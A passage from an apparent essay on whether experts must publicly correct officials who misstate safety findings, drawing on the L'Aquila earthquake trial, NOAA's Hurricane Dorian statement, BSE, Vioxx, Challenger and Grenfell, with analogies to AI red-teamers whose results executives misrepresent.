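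A few hours before the experts met, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, recorded a television interview. He said the scientific community had told him "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. He joked that viewers should go home and have a glass of wine. The interview aired after the meeting, so viewers could easily have taken it for the experts' conclusion.

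Eos reported that most experts say the claim about energy was false. Each whole step up the magnitude scale represents about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,000 tremors like the one on 30 March to release as much as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. The idea may have come from Bertolaso rather than the commission's scientists. A wiretap released during the trial implicated him in planting it and in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public.

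Six scientists and engineers attended the meeting on 31 March, along with De Bernardinis and some local officials. Accounts of their conclusions differ. According to Eos, they thought a major earthquake was unlikely but could not rule it out. The minutes are more categorical and record that Franco Barberi, a volcanologist and the commission's vice-president, concluded there was no reason to call a series of small shocks a precursor of a strong one. Giulio Selvaggi, who ran the national earthquake centre, later told the appeal court that he had shown a map with L'Aquila in the highest hazard category.

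On the night of 5 April, several strong shocks sent people out into the streets. Alexander investigated what happened to a family of three. The daughter slept in the car, but her parents took the advice of civil protection staff and went back to bed. At 3.32 a.m. an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 brought down part of their building and killed them both. The earthquake killed 309 people in all.

### The charge

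Italian prosecutors accused seven men of assessing the earthquake danger in L'Aquila carelessly and giving the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information". They did not charge the men with failing to predict the earthquake or to alert the population, and Alexander points out that this was explicit from the start of the trial. Many people still believe that Italy tried its scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. About 5,000 American scientists signed a petition against the charges, and the head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science sent it to Italy's president with a letter saying that the case seemed to rest on a failure to alert the population.

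The indictment, which the trial judge reproduced in his statement of reasons (Billi, in *Motivazione*), alleged manslaughter and injury through negligent cooperation, meaning that the seven had been careless together. The joint charge mattered because those who had not spoken to the press could be guilty only if they shared responsibility for the message that reached the public.

The judge, Marco Billi, also had to decide whether the message had changed what the victims did. According to Scotti in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, Billi heard relatives and friends describe how each victim had behaved during earlier tremors, whether the victim knew what the experts had concluded, and what the victim did afterwards. He excluded some deaths on this basis, including that of an elderly woman who had always slept near the door so that she could leave quickly. Her roof fell too suddenly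 for any precaution to save her. By the time of the appeal, the case concerned 29 of the 309 deaths.

### Two courts on the same silence

In October 2012 Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. The law that set up the commission required its members to assess risks, and he held that they had done this badly and had misinformed the public, though he agreed that nobody could have predicted the earthquake. He reasoned that if scientists cannot predict an earthquake, they also cannot predict that there won't be one. He based the duty on their official role, so they would not have been liable if they had expressed the same opinions at a scientific conference.

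Billi also faulted the other experts for not challenging the energy idea when Barberi raised it at the meeting. In *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, the science journalist Edwin Cartlidge (2015) compared this reasoning with that of the three appeal judges, who acquitted the six experts in November 2014. The judges accepted that official reassurance had been decisive in keeping some victims indoors. But they blamed only De Bernardinis, for "negligence and imprudence" in his interview. They wrote that the others could not be held responsible for something they had never discussed.

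| | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Did reassurance keep some victims indoors? | Yes | Yes |
| Who was to blame for it? | All seven men | De Bernardinis alone |
| Were the other experts answerable for the energy idea? | Yes, because they did not challenge it | No, because they never discussed it |
| What standard applied? | The duties that the law gave the commission | The science of the time |
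| The six experts | Six years each | Acquitted |
| De Bernardinis | Six years | Guilty on 13 counts and cleared on 16; two years, suspended |

The two courts may have been describing the same moment. If Barberi mentioned the idea and nobody responded, Billi could call that a failure to object and the appeal judges could say it was not discussed. Silence can reasonably be taken as agreement in a meeting like this one, where the state had asked a few experts for their opinions, but not after a broadcast that named none of them.

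Scotti criticised the trial judge's distinction between predicting an earthquake and predicting its risk. She asked how anyone could predict the risk an earthquake poses if nobody can foresee the earthquake or its strength. She thought the courts would do more good by pursuing people who put up unsafe buildings. She is probably right about the buildings, but a person can estimate a risk without predicting an event. The red team's 7% is an estimate of this kind, because it gives a rate of success without predicting which attempt will succeed.

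Seismologists also criticised the appeal judges, who had found no reason to think that the swarm raised the risk of a major earthquake. The judges said that before L'Aquila, scientists had not taken seriously the idea that small earthquakes trigger larger ones. Francesco Mulargia of the University of Bologna, a member of the commission by 2015, told Cartlidge that it was "scientifically false" to say a cluster of tremors made no difference. He said that 99 swarms out of 100 lead to nothing, but that a swarm is still an important warning sign.

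If a destructive earthquake strikes an area once every 300 years on average, the chance of one in any six months, about as long as this swarm had lasted, is about 1 in 600. Mulargia's 1 in 100 would be six times as high. An expert could therefore have honestly said that a disaster was unlikely, but "no danger" would have been wrong, and the difference mattered to a family deciding whether to sleep in the car.

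Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to INGV, the national geophysics institute where two of the six had worked. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reported. The court reviews only questions of law, so its ruling could not settle the argument about swarms.

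### Blame without a crime

The six experts may still have had a duty to correct De Bernardinis, even though they were acquitted. To convict someone of manslaughter, a court needs proof that he broke a legal duty and so caused a particular death, but keeping quiet can be wrong even if nobody traces a death to it. Lucy Jones, a science adviser at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the verdict was "an appropriate criminal outcome" because the scientists' analysis was technically correct. She added that seismologists should not treat it as a vindication, since they need to take responsibility for how their information reaches people.

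There are good reasons to keep criminal law out of most such cases. Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Scientific American that the possibility of prosecution would discourage experts from giving honest opinions. AI testers would probably react the same way. If a red-teamer could go to prison for failing to correct an executive, her safest course would be to avoid learning what executives say, or to hedge every result so heavily that nobody could misquote it.

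A moral duty to correct the claim would depend on whether the experts knew about it, and neither court based its reasoning on that question, at least as Scotti and Cartlidge summarise it. Suppose one of the six experts had watched the interview on the evening of 31 March. He would have learned that an official was crediting "the scientific community" with a claim that most of that community rejected. The people relying on it were his neighbours or his hosts, and they were deciding where to sleep. He would have had five days before the earthquake to call a reporter, and he could have explained without any confidential data that small tremors don't use up the energy of a large one. It is hard to think of a good excuse for staying silent in that position.

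An expert who never saw the interview could not have corrected it, but he could have asked what the department planned to tell the public, particularly if he knew the meeting was meant to calm people. Billi wrote that the defendants had taken a "conscious and uncritical" part in a media operation. Even if that was too weak a basis for a prison sentence, it is a fair criticism of anyone who lends a scientific reputation to a publicity exercise without asking what the public will be told.

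### Twenty minutes in Alabama

On 1 September 2019 Hurricane Dorian was approaching the United States. Early forecasts had shown it crossing Florida into the Gulf of Mexico and heading towards Alabama, but its expected path had since moved east. The state of Alabama had stopped its regular storm briefings the day before. At 10:51 Eastern time President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". At 11:11 the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham tweeted: "Alabama will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian."

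The three forecasters on duty and their manager all testified that they had not seen Trump's tweet when they posted theirs, though people often tell this as a story about scientists who stood up to a president. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found nothing to contradict them (*Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts*, 2020), and phone records support their account. Six people had called since the shift began to ask whether Dorian would hit Alabama, four of them before the president tweeted. The forecaster in charge of social media reasoned that many others must be wondering the same thing and answered them all at once. One forecaster told investigators that "part of our job is to dispel rumors".

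The Birmingham office's correction is therefore poor evidence that scientists will knowingly contradict a president. It better illustrates what happens when correcting false claims is a routine part of a job. The forecasters checked a rumour against their forecast and posted the answer, regardless of who had started it. It is impossible to say whether they would have hesitated if they had known the rumour came from the president.

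Their tweet was also too absolute in saying "NOT", because on 1 September there was still a small chance of tropical-storm-force winds in the state's south-eastern corner. Neil Jacobs, the acting head of NOAA, the agency that runs the Weather Service, acknowledged this but thought the office had been right about how to communicate the risk to people in Alabama. NOAA (2022) has posted his written objections to the later inquiry, in which he quoted an interview summary that records this view.

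De Bernardinis had given an absolute reassurance too, but the two cases differ in more than what the hurricane and the earthquake then did. The Birmingham forecasters were simplifying a forecast that they had the expertise and authority to make, and they left out only a small chance of strong winds. De Bernardinis offered a false physical explanation and credited it to scientists who were about to meet, which would have been just as careless if no earthquake had come.

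### The rebuke and the inquiry

On 4 September Trump displayed a NOAA forecast map that someone had altered with a marker. The next day his acting chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, asked the Commerce Secretary for "a correction or an explanation or both" of the Birmingham tweet. On 6 September NOAA, which is part of the Commerce Department, followed the department's direction and issued an unsigned statement that the Birmingham office had spoken "in absolute terms" inconsistent with the available probabilities.

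Senior staff at NOAA had known for days that the Birmingham forecasters had not been responding to the president when they tweeted. Susan Buchanan (2019), the Weather Service's head of public affairs, had told NOAA's communications team this in an email on the morning of 2 September. The press office told reporters that the storm's path did not include Alabama, but the agency did not publicly explain why the forecasters had tweeted. Julie Roberts, NOAA's communications director, told the inspector general that it was "a White House story" and that such stories normally fade if nobody adds to them. She conceded that, in hindsight, the agency would have dealt with it more directly.

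That silence mattered because Mulvaney's request appears to have rested on the belief that the office had "intentionally contradicted" the president. A short public explanation on 2 September would have removed the basis for the request. He might still have demanded a rebuke, but the forecasters would at least have had their agency's account on record.

After four complaints, NOAA asked the independent National Academy of Public Administration to investigate. The Academy's panel found that Jacobs and Roberts had twice broken the ethics code for science managers in NOAA's scientific integrity policy, first by not consulting the Birmingham office about a statement on its work, and then by issuing that statement, which was driven by political pressure and wrongly criticised the forecasters. Volz (2020), in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, accepted both findings on NOAA's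 behalf. The panel cleared the agency of improperly restricting scientists through its instructions about handling the media.

Jacobs and Roberts had objected to the statement internally and asked twice for the reference to Birmingham to be removed. When nobody removed it, they released the statement as a NOAA document anyway. Volz thought the edit might have avoided the violation, but did not treat their requests for it as a defence. The same reasoning would apply to an AI laboratory's head of safety who argues against a false sentence in a press release, loses, and then publishes it under the safety team's name. She has done more than stay silent, because she has presented the false sentence to the public as her team's own.

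The policy covered only NOAA's own people, so it did not apply to anyone in the White House or the upper levels of the Commerce Department. Jacobs denied breaking it, and the panel recommended no punishment for him, which NOAA's acting chief scientist regretted, according to the American Institute of Physics. The inspector general concluded in a separate report that the department had rebuked the forecasters "for doing their jobs", according to Courthouse News. She warned that the rebuke could make forecasters more reluctant to issue safety messages.

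### Why it was easier for the forecasters

The Birmingham forecasters knew what the forecast said and knew, from the phone calls, that the public was mistaken about it. The L'Aquila experts had the scientific knowledge, but it isn't clear that all of them knew what De Bernardinis had told the public. A researcher can fairly be blamed for silence only if she knows both the science and that the public has been misinformed about it, as the red-teamer who has read the interview does.

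Their job also included informing the public. Billi tried to find a similar duty in the law on the Major Risks Commission, but the appeal judges thought that law too vague to judge guilt by. Even Billi's reasoning would not apply to most red-teamers, because nobody has appointed them to advise the public and their work usually ends with a report to managers. It applies better to an evaluator organisation that publishes its own results, or to a government institute that has promised to keep the public informed. A minister who sets up such an institute could settle the question in advance by stating in its remit who must correct false accounts of its tests.

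Finally, the forecasters had an official account and could post without asking anyone. Correcting a rumour took them a few minutes on a Sunday morning, and none of them had to decide whether to become a whistleblower. A red-teamer in the same position would have to find a reporter, check her contract and probably call a lawyer. That does not excuse her if lives depend on what she knows, but it makes silence much more likely. An employer that wants corrections can change this with little effort by giving its testers a place to publish and promising not to interfere.

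The promise did not fully protect the forecasters, whose own agency publicly rebuked them five days later. But the policy let other people file complaints on their behalf and gave an independent panel written rules for judging the agency's leaders.

### What the policy says now

The scientific integrity policy that NOAA's website lists as current dates from January 2021, seven months after Volz's decision. Under that policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2021), scientists "may speak freely to the media and the public" about findings from their official work, subject to departmental rules on communications and protected information. They also have the right to review and correct any official communication that cites their research, and NOAA promises not to release one that relies on a scientist's original work unless that scientist approves of the description.

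On paper, this would have stopped the statement of 6 September. It would not have stopped the president's tweet, which was not a NOAA communication, though a forecaster could have told a reporter what the forecast was. NOAA staff must report suspected scientific misconduct immediately through official channels. They may also correct the record publicly by speaking to the press, but they are not required to, which puts the policy closer to the cautious view than to the strict one.

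The rules around this policy have become weaker. The version NOAA (2024) adopted three years later went further than the original. It forbade anyone to make scientists alter findings in "communications of all kinds" and named political interference as a form of improper influence. In May 2025 the White House's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* returned agencies to the policies in force on 19 January 2021 until they wrote new ones. It also put a senior appointee, chosen by the agency's head, in charge of the process for judging alleged violations. If the Dorian affair happened again, that person could be an appointee of the president whose claim the scientists had contradicted.

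In August 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its scientific integrity policy and cut the language that banned political interference (NPR, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, 2026). The National Science Foundation removed similar language (McKenzie, *Science Agencies Pull 'Political Interference' Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies*, 2026). The administration says it wants to restore public trust in government science. Critics such as Barbati-Dajches, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, say its changes have weakened scientists' protections across the government (*A Not So Happy Anniversary*, 2026).

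The Department of Commerce's new order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), requires the department to correct errors in scientific information, even honest ones, and to notify the appropriate audiences inside and outside government. But it gives individual scientists no right to speak or to review how officials describe their work. NOAA's policy must not conflict with the order. Since the order doesn't address either right, both appear to survive in NOAA's policy for now, though NOAA could drop them when it next revises the policy.

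The departmental order also covers staff at the American government's AI testing centre, which is part of the same department, but NOAA's promises don't cover them. A tester there who heard an official say the centre had "certified" a model would have to rely on the department's older rules about public communications and whatever her own agency had promised her.

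## Would a correction have saved lives? Cases from medicine and engineering

An employee deciding whether to go public rarely has the strong evidence of success that Richard De George's last condition requires. But inquiries and lawsuits have reconstructed several disasters in enough detail to show who knew what and how long they had to speak up. In four of these (BSE in British cattle, the painkiller Vioxx, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the fire at Grenfell Tower in London), people in authority described something as safer than the evidence supported. A public correction would have been most likely to save lives at Grenfell and least likely the night before *Challenger* launched.

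### BSE and the missing sentence

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it in late 1986. Two years later ministers asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party of four on the risks. None of the four specialised in this kind of disease. In February 1989 they reported that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". They added that if they were wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

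The working party had no direct evidence about people. It reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, which people had eaten for two centuries without apparent harm. Its judgement was sensible, but it was provisional, as the working party told readers in the sentence about being wrong.

Ministers and officials repeated the judgement without that sentence. According to the BSE Inquiry, the government told people for ten years that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans and that beef was safe to eat. In May 1990 a pet cat died of a disease that looked like BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the comparison with sheep was now much less reassuring. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

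On 20 March 1996, health secretary Stephen Dorrell told Parliament that ten young people had contracted a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease, probably from BSE. The national surveillance unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (NCJDRSU, 2025) lists 178 deaths from vCJD, the most recent in 2016.

The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the government's campaign of reassurance was a mistake but not a lie, because ministers believed what they said. Officials had lost sight of Southwood's warning and cited his report for years as if it had settled the question. Phillips criticized the scientists less harshly, but he thought they should have explained why they wanted certain offal kept out of baby food when everyone else was still eating it.

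Later advisers reassured the public themselves. In December 1995 John Pattison, who chaired the government's expert committee on BSE, accepted an invitation to write to a newspaper. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), a commentary on the inquiry, quotes his letter as expressing "a high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe. Phillips held that the committee's job was to advise ministers, not to be seen supporting the beef market, and the commentary supports that view. The L'Aquila experts were open to a similar criticism.

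Correcting the record in 1989 or 1990 would have been easy. Southwood's report was public, so any member of the working party could have quoted the missing sentence in a letter to a newspaper without breaking a confidence. Richard Lacey, a prominent microbiologist at Leeds, did challenge the reassurance. He said in 1990 that the country might lose a generation, and a committee of MPs dismissed him as out of touch with reality. He was right that people could catch the disease, but the toll has so far been far smaller than he warned it might be. A correction from Southwood himself would have been more modest and much harder to dismiss.

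It is less clear how many people a correction would have saved. In November 1989 the government banned the riskiest offal from human food. Chen and Wang (2014), in *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population*, used a count of infected cattle that entered the food supply undetected, most of them in the last year before symptoms. About 43,000 entered between 1980 and 1989, and about 237,000 between 1990 and 1996. On these figures, 85% of the infected animals entered after the ban began. Each of these carried only slightly less risk than those before the ban. Chen and Wang assumed that the spinal cord reaching food from each carcass fell from 3.3 to 1.5 grams, while 27 grams of infectious nerve tissue beside the spine still got through.

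The dates of the deaths suggest that more of the damage had already been done. Of the 178 victims, 84 had died by the end of 2000. If the disease usually takes at least ten years to kill, most of those 84 caught it by 1990. *What Do We Feed to Food-Production Animals?*, a review of animal feed, likewise suggests that exposure may have peaked in 1989 and 1990. If a correction had changed enough people's habits to halve infections from 1991 onwards, it would have saved about 47 of the other 94 victims.

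A correction might have had its main effect in slaughterhouses rather than kitchens. Phillips found that the government had not explained the possible risk to humans even to the people enforcing its precautions. In 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses. A meat inspector who had read that the implications might be "extremely serious" would have had more reason to check for spinal cord.

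### Vioxx, which critics did correct

The drug company Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach. In its VIGOR trial, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. The Vioxx patients had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks. The paper on the trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, reported 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. By then, Merck had told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of three more on Vioxx, for a total of 20.

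Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. The trial could not rule this out because no patients took a placebo. But to explain a fivefold difference in heart attacks on its own, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of them, and aspirin had prevented fewer than half even in its most favourable large trial. Naproxen might have explained part of the difference, but that was a poor reason to assume that Vioxx had not contributed.

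In May 2001 Merck described Vioxx's cardiovascular safety profile as "favorable" in a press release. Its sales force was giving doctors the same impression, in part with a card that made Vioxx look many times safer than rival painkillers and left out the VIGOR trial. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide, records that the FDA also objected to false statements sales staff made about the trial at two pharmacists' meetings that June.

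On 17 September 2001, the FDA sent Merck a warning letter saying that its Vioxx campaign "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" (quoted in BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion*, 2001). The agency told Merck to write to doctors correcting its claims and asked to see that letter before it went out, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA issues a warning to Merck over Vioxx*. The FDA posted its own warning letter online four days after sending it. This was close to an ideal public correction because it was quick and specific and came from the regulator with power over the drug.

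Independent researchers had reported signs of increased heart risk even sooner, in a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that August, and Merck added a warning to the label in April 2002, according to KFF Health News' *Recall of Merck Arthritis Drug Vioxx Recall Leads to New Questions*. Yet worldwide sales in 2003 were about $2.5 billion, much the same as in 2001. Merck withdrew the drug only on 30 September 2004, after another trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes than with a placebo. Merck told doctors that the extra risk seemed to begin after 18 months of use. The drug was on the market for longer after the FDA's letter than before it.

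The VIGOR paper's academic authors did not publicly correct the press release, and how much they knew is disputed. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern" saying that at least two authors, both Merck employees, had known about the three missing heart attacks months before publication. The academic authors answered that leaving those attacks out was proper because they happened after a cut-off date set in advance. The editors replied that the cut-off for counting heart problems was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, and that nobody had told them or the academics.

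That defence applies to the paper as published, but not to its authors' silence in 2001. The FDA had published the full figures by February of that year, before an advisory meeting, so an author who followed the debate could have quoted them. Jennifer Hrachovec, a Seattle pharmacist, did so when she raised the missing heart attacks with the journal's editor on a radio phone-in. She then sent a letter, which the journal declined to publish. An editor would have found it much harder to refuse the same letter from one of the paper's authors. Merck, meanwhile, was using reprints of the paper to sell the drug.

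Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary widely. Berman (2021) cites a report by David Graham, an FDA scientist, that linked the drug to 27,785 heart attacks and deaths. Graham reached this figure by estimating what would have happened if the same patients had taken a rival drug, Celebrex. In a later paper, he used the risks seen in trials to estimate 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck and some of Graham's managers rejected his methods. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault.

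On any of these estimates, a small change in prescribing would have spared many people. If Graham's lower figure is right and half of those cases came after September 2001, persuading one more patient in twenty to switch would have prevented about 700 cases. But Vioxx is also the clearest evidence that an accurate, prominent and authoritative correction can leave most behaviour unchanged. In *Failing the Public Health*, the cardiologist Eric Topol placed more weight on the lack of a trial designed to measure heart risk in patients who already had heart disease. Merck never ran one, and the FDA never ordered one. Without that evidence, doctors who liked the drug could go on believing that naproxen protected the heart, rather than that Vioxx harmed it.

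### Challenger, where the engineers did object

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The rubber O-rings that should have sealed the joint had stiffened in the cold.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew about the weakness. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of human life. The company set up a small team to work on the seals but gave it few resources. The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Boisjoly and his colleagues told NASA by teleconference not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers objected. Thiokol's executives then talked among themselves, overruled the engineers and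 recommended a launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so an executive in Utah signed it instead.

The engineers were right, but their evidence was poorly presented. Their charts showed damage on the coldest flight and also on a warm one, which made temperature look unimportant. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage, a comparison nobody had made that night. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had some ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. If cold had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

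Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's odds, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the flight record was too short to show who was right. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, and a vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of failure on each flight would do that about 79% of the time. By the end of the programme in 2011, two of the 135 flights had ended in the loss of a shuttle, or about 1 in 68.

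Feynman, a physicist, did not know if NASA's managers believed their own number. If they did, he wrote, it showed "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. He thought the worst result was encouraging ordinary citizens to fly in the shuttle as though it were as safe as an airliner. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes his verdict that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". By his own later account, he threatened to take his name off the commission's report unless it printed his appendix unaltered and dropped a recommendation praising NASA. The commission printed the appendix and turned the recommendation into a closing thought, and he did not have to carry out his threat.

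Two corrections might have helped the Challenger crew. An engineer could have told the public in 1985 that the real odds of losing a shuttle were about 1 in 100. McAuliffe might then have stayed at home, although professional astronauts would probably still have flown. Or Boisjoly could have called a reporter after the teleconference. He had only about twelve hours before launch, most of them at night, and his own employer had just rejected his technical argument, so it seems very unlikely that a news story would have stopped the launch.

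McDonald's correction came too late to save the crew, but it was still useful. On 10 February, while NASA officials were testifying to the commission behind closed doors, he stood up at the back of the room and told the commissioners that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. His account and the documents Boisjoly supplied turned the investigation towards the decision to launch. Thiokol stripped both men of much of their work. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, and no booster seal failed in the 110 shuttle flights that followed. He retired as a vice-president in 2001.

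Boisjoly fared worse. Some colleagues and neighbours in his small Utah town shunned him, and one man said he would leave his own children on Boisjoly's doorstep if Boisjoly wrecked the company. Boisjoly went on sick leave within months and never worked for Thiokol again. A scientific society gave him a prize, and he spent years lecturing to engineering students. Both men told the commission the same truth, but their careers afterwards were very different, so neither outcome is a safe guide to what a red-teamer should expect.

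### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire that started in a fourth-floor kitchen spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, builders had covered the tower in combustible insulation and, over it, aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The public inquiry concluded in 2019 that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. In its final report, in September 2024, the inquiry accused the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation of "systematic dishonesty".

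Fire tests in France in 2004 and 2005 showed that Arconic's panels performed far worse when folded into box-shaped "cassettes", the form later used at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic concealed this from the British market and let a certification body issue a certificate that suggested a much better rating. One of the company's technical managers wrote in an internal email that such panels were dangerous on the outside of buildings, and called this opinion anti-commercial, but Arconic kept selling them.

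Most of the insulation came from Celotex. A wall containing it failed a large fire test in early 2014. For a second test that May, the company added fire-resistant boards at critical points, close to the instruments whose readings determined whether the wall passed. The wall passed, and the published description of the test left out the boards. Celotex then marketed the insulation for buildings over 18 metres tall. Jonathan Roper, who worked on the launch in his early twenties, told the inquiry that he had found this deeply uncomfortable and had talked to his parents about it at the time, but he did not tell anyone who could have stopped it.

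A third company, Kingspan, supplied a small part of the insulation. It had relied for years on a test of an earlier version of its product, even after the new version burned badly. All three companies dispute parts of the inquiry's findings or deny that their conduct caused the deaths.

The tests took place at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that was by then private. The inquiry found BRE complicit in the second Celotex test and criticised its work on cladding as unprofessional and lacking in rigour. BRE had also known about the danger of the panels' core material since at least 2001, when a similar panel it tested for the government burned violently within minutes. Officials did not publish the result or tighten the building rules, which for the next sixteen years accepted a fire rating that such panels could obtain.

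The people who did speak in public had none of this evidence. In November 2016 a residents' group wrote on its blog that only a catastrophe would expose how badly their landlord managed the building. The landlord treated the group as troublemakers. If the group had been able to attach the 2001 test result, the fire brigade or a journalist would have had something to check.

A public correction had a better chance of saving lives here than in any of the other cases. The claims concerned named products on sale to builders. The design team chose the panels in 2014 and builders installed them over the following two years, so anyone at Arconic, Celotex, BRE or the ministry had plenty of time to correct them. The audience was also a small group of architects, contractors, building inspectors and insurers, any one of whom could have refused the product.

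The effect of a correction would still have depended on which claim it addressed. If Roper had exposed the Celotex test, the contractors might have bought different insulation and put the same panels over it, and the fire would probably still have climbed the building. A correction about the panels would have been the most valuable. The inquiry also found several firms on the project incompetent, and an architect who didn't check a product's fire rating might also have missed a letter in the trade press. But publication in 2001 would have given the government a strong reason to change the rules, and competent firms elsewhere would have stopped buying the panels. After the fire, officials tested the panels openly and within months found similar ones on hundreds of other tall buildings.

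### Where a correction had a chance

| Case | Finding | Public claim | Response of those who knew | Time left to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSE | Risk probably remote, very serious if not | Beef is safe | Most let the claim stand; some advisers joined in | About seven years |
| Vioxx | 20 heart attacks against 4 | "Favorable" heart safety | Outside researchers and the FDA objected; academic authors did not | Over three years |
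| *Challenger* | O-rings at risk in the cold; odds near 1 in 100 | Odds of 1 in 100,000 | Engineers objected internally and lost | Six months from Boisjoly's memo |
| Grenfell | Panels and insulation burned in tests | Suitable for tall buildings | Companies hid results; officials did not publish | Sixteen years from the 2001 test |

Timing explains much of the difference, but Vioxx stayed on the market for three years after a good correction. Patients who took Vioxx felt less pain every day, while the extra heart attacks were rare enough that a doctor might never connect one with the drug. A builder, by contrast, had little reason to prefer a flammable panel to a fire-resistant one that looked the same and cost slightly more. Corrections therefore seem most likely to work when the listener can switch to something nearly as good. A correction about an AI model would probably have more effect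 on a hospital still choosing among several models than on a company that has already rebuilt its business around one.

No insider in these cases could have met De George's last condition at the time. Nobody at BRE in 2001 could have shown that publishing one test would prevent a fire in a particular tower in 2017, though publishing it would still have been right. Requiring strong evidence of success would excuse the silence that did the most damage, which is a good reason to relax that condition in the cautious view.

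### Silence and failed warnings

Before the *Challenger* launch, Boisjoly and McDonald clearly warned the people who could have stopped it, as the engineers' code requires when someone overrules them. People often cite the disaster as proof that engineers should speak up, but the failure lay with managers who could dismiss the warning and with the lack of anyone outside the chain of command whom the engineers could call. A stricter duty to object would not have stopped the launch, but a safety officer with the power to halt the countdown might have.

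Roper, the silent officials and the VIGOR academics are better examples of what a duty to correct is for. Each had, or could easily get, information that contradicted a public claim, and none told the people relying on that claim. Blaming them all equally would ignore that some were freer to speak than others. The academics could have quoted published figures and kept their university posts. Roper was in his first job and would have had to accuse his employer of fraud. BRE's staff were working for the officials who decided what to publish, and a client's confidentiality terms can bind a laboratory much as they bind an AI evaluator.

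The Southwood scientists are the hardest to judge. They had already published their warning, which a reasonable person might consider enough, but the public heard ministers on television and seldom read the report. A red-teamer is in much the same position if her "14 of 200" appears on page 90 of a system card while the chief executive tells millions of people that testing "found no way". She has disclosed the finding, but the chief executive's statement still misleads people.

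### The cases nobody remembers

All four cases became famous because people died, so they are a poor sample of disputes between experts and the people who speak for them. Suppose 1,000 testers each believe that an executive has played down a danger, 500 of them are right, and ten of those 500 dangers go on to kill someone. A historian who studies only the disasters will find ten testers, all of them right, and might conclude that testers who disagree with management are nearly always right, when only half of them are.

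Some mistaken public objections become famous, usually because they caused harm. In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield told a press conference that parents should avoid the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, although his paper described only twelve children and had not shown that the vaccine caused their condition. Health officials said the vaccine was safe, and they were right. Over the next six years the share of young children in England who received it fell from about 91% to 80%, and measles returned. The journal eventually retracted the paper. A parent in 1998 who remembered Gummer and the burger could not easily have known that this time the officials, not the dissenting scientist, were telling the truth.

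Successful warnings also go unnoticed. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier calculated that the kind of storm New York could expect about once every 16 years might bring down the new Citicorp tower in Manhattan. He told the owners, who sent welders in at night to strengthen the joints. A misleading press release mentioned only some extra welding, and the public learned the real reason from a magazine article 17 years later. If a storm had brought the tower down before the repair, engineering students would know the case as a scandal about that press release. Government engineers who have since recalculated the wind loads doubt that the danger was as great as LeMessurier feared, so the repair may have saved thousands of lives or none.

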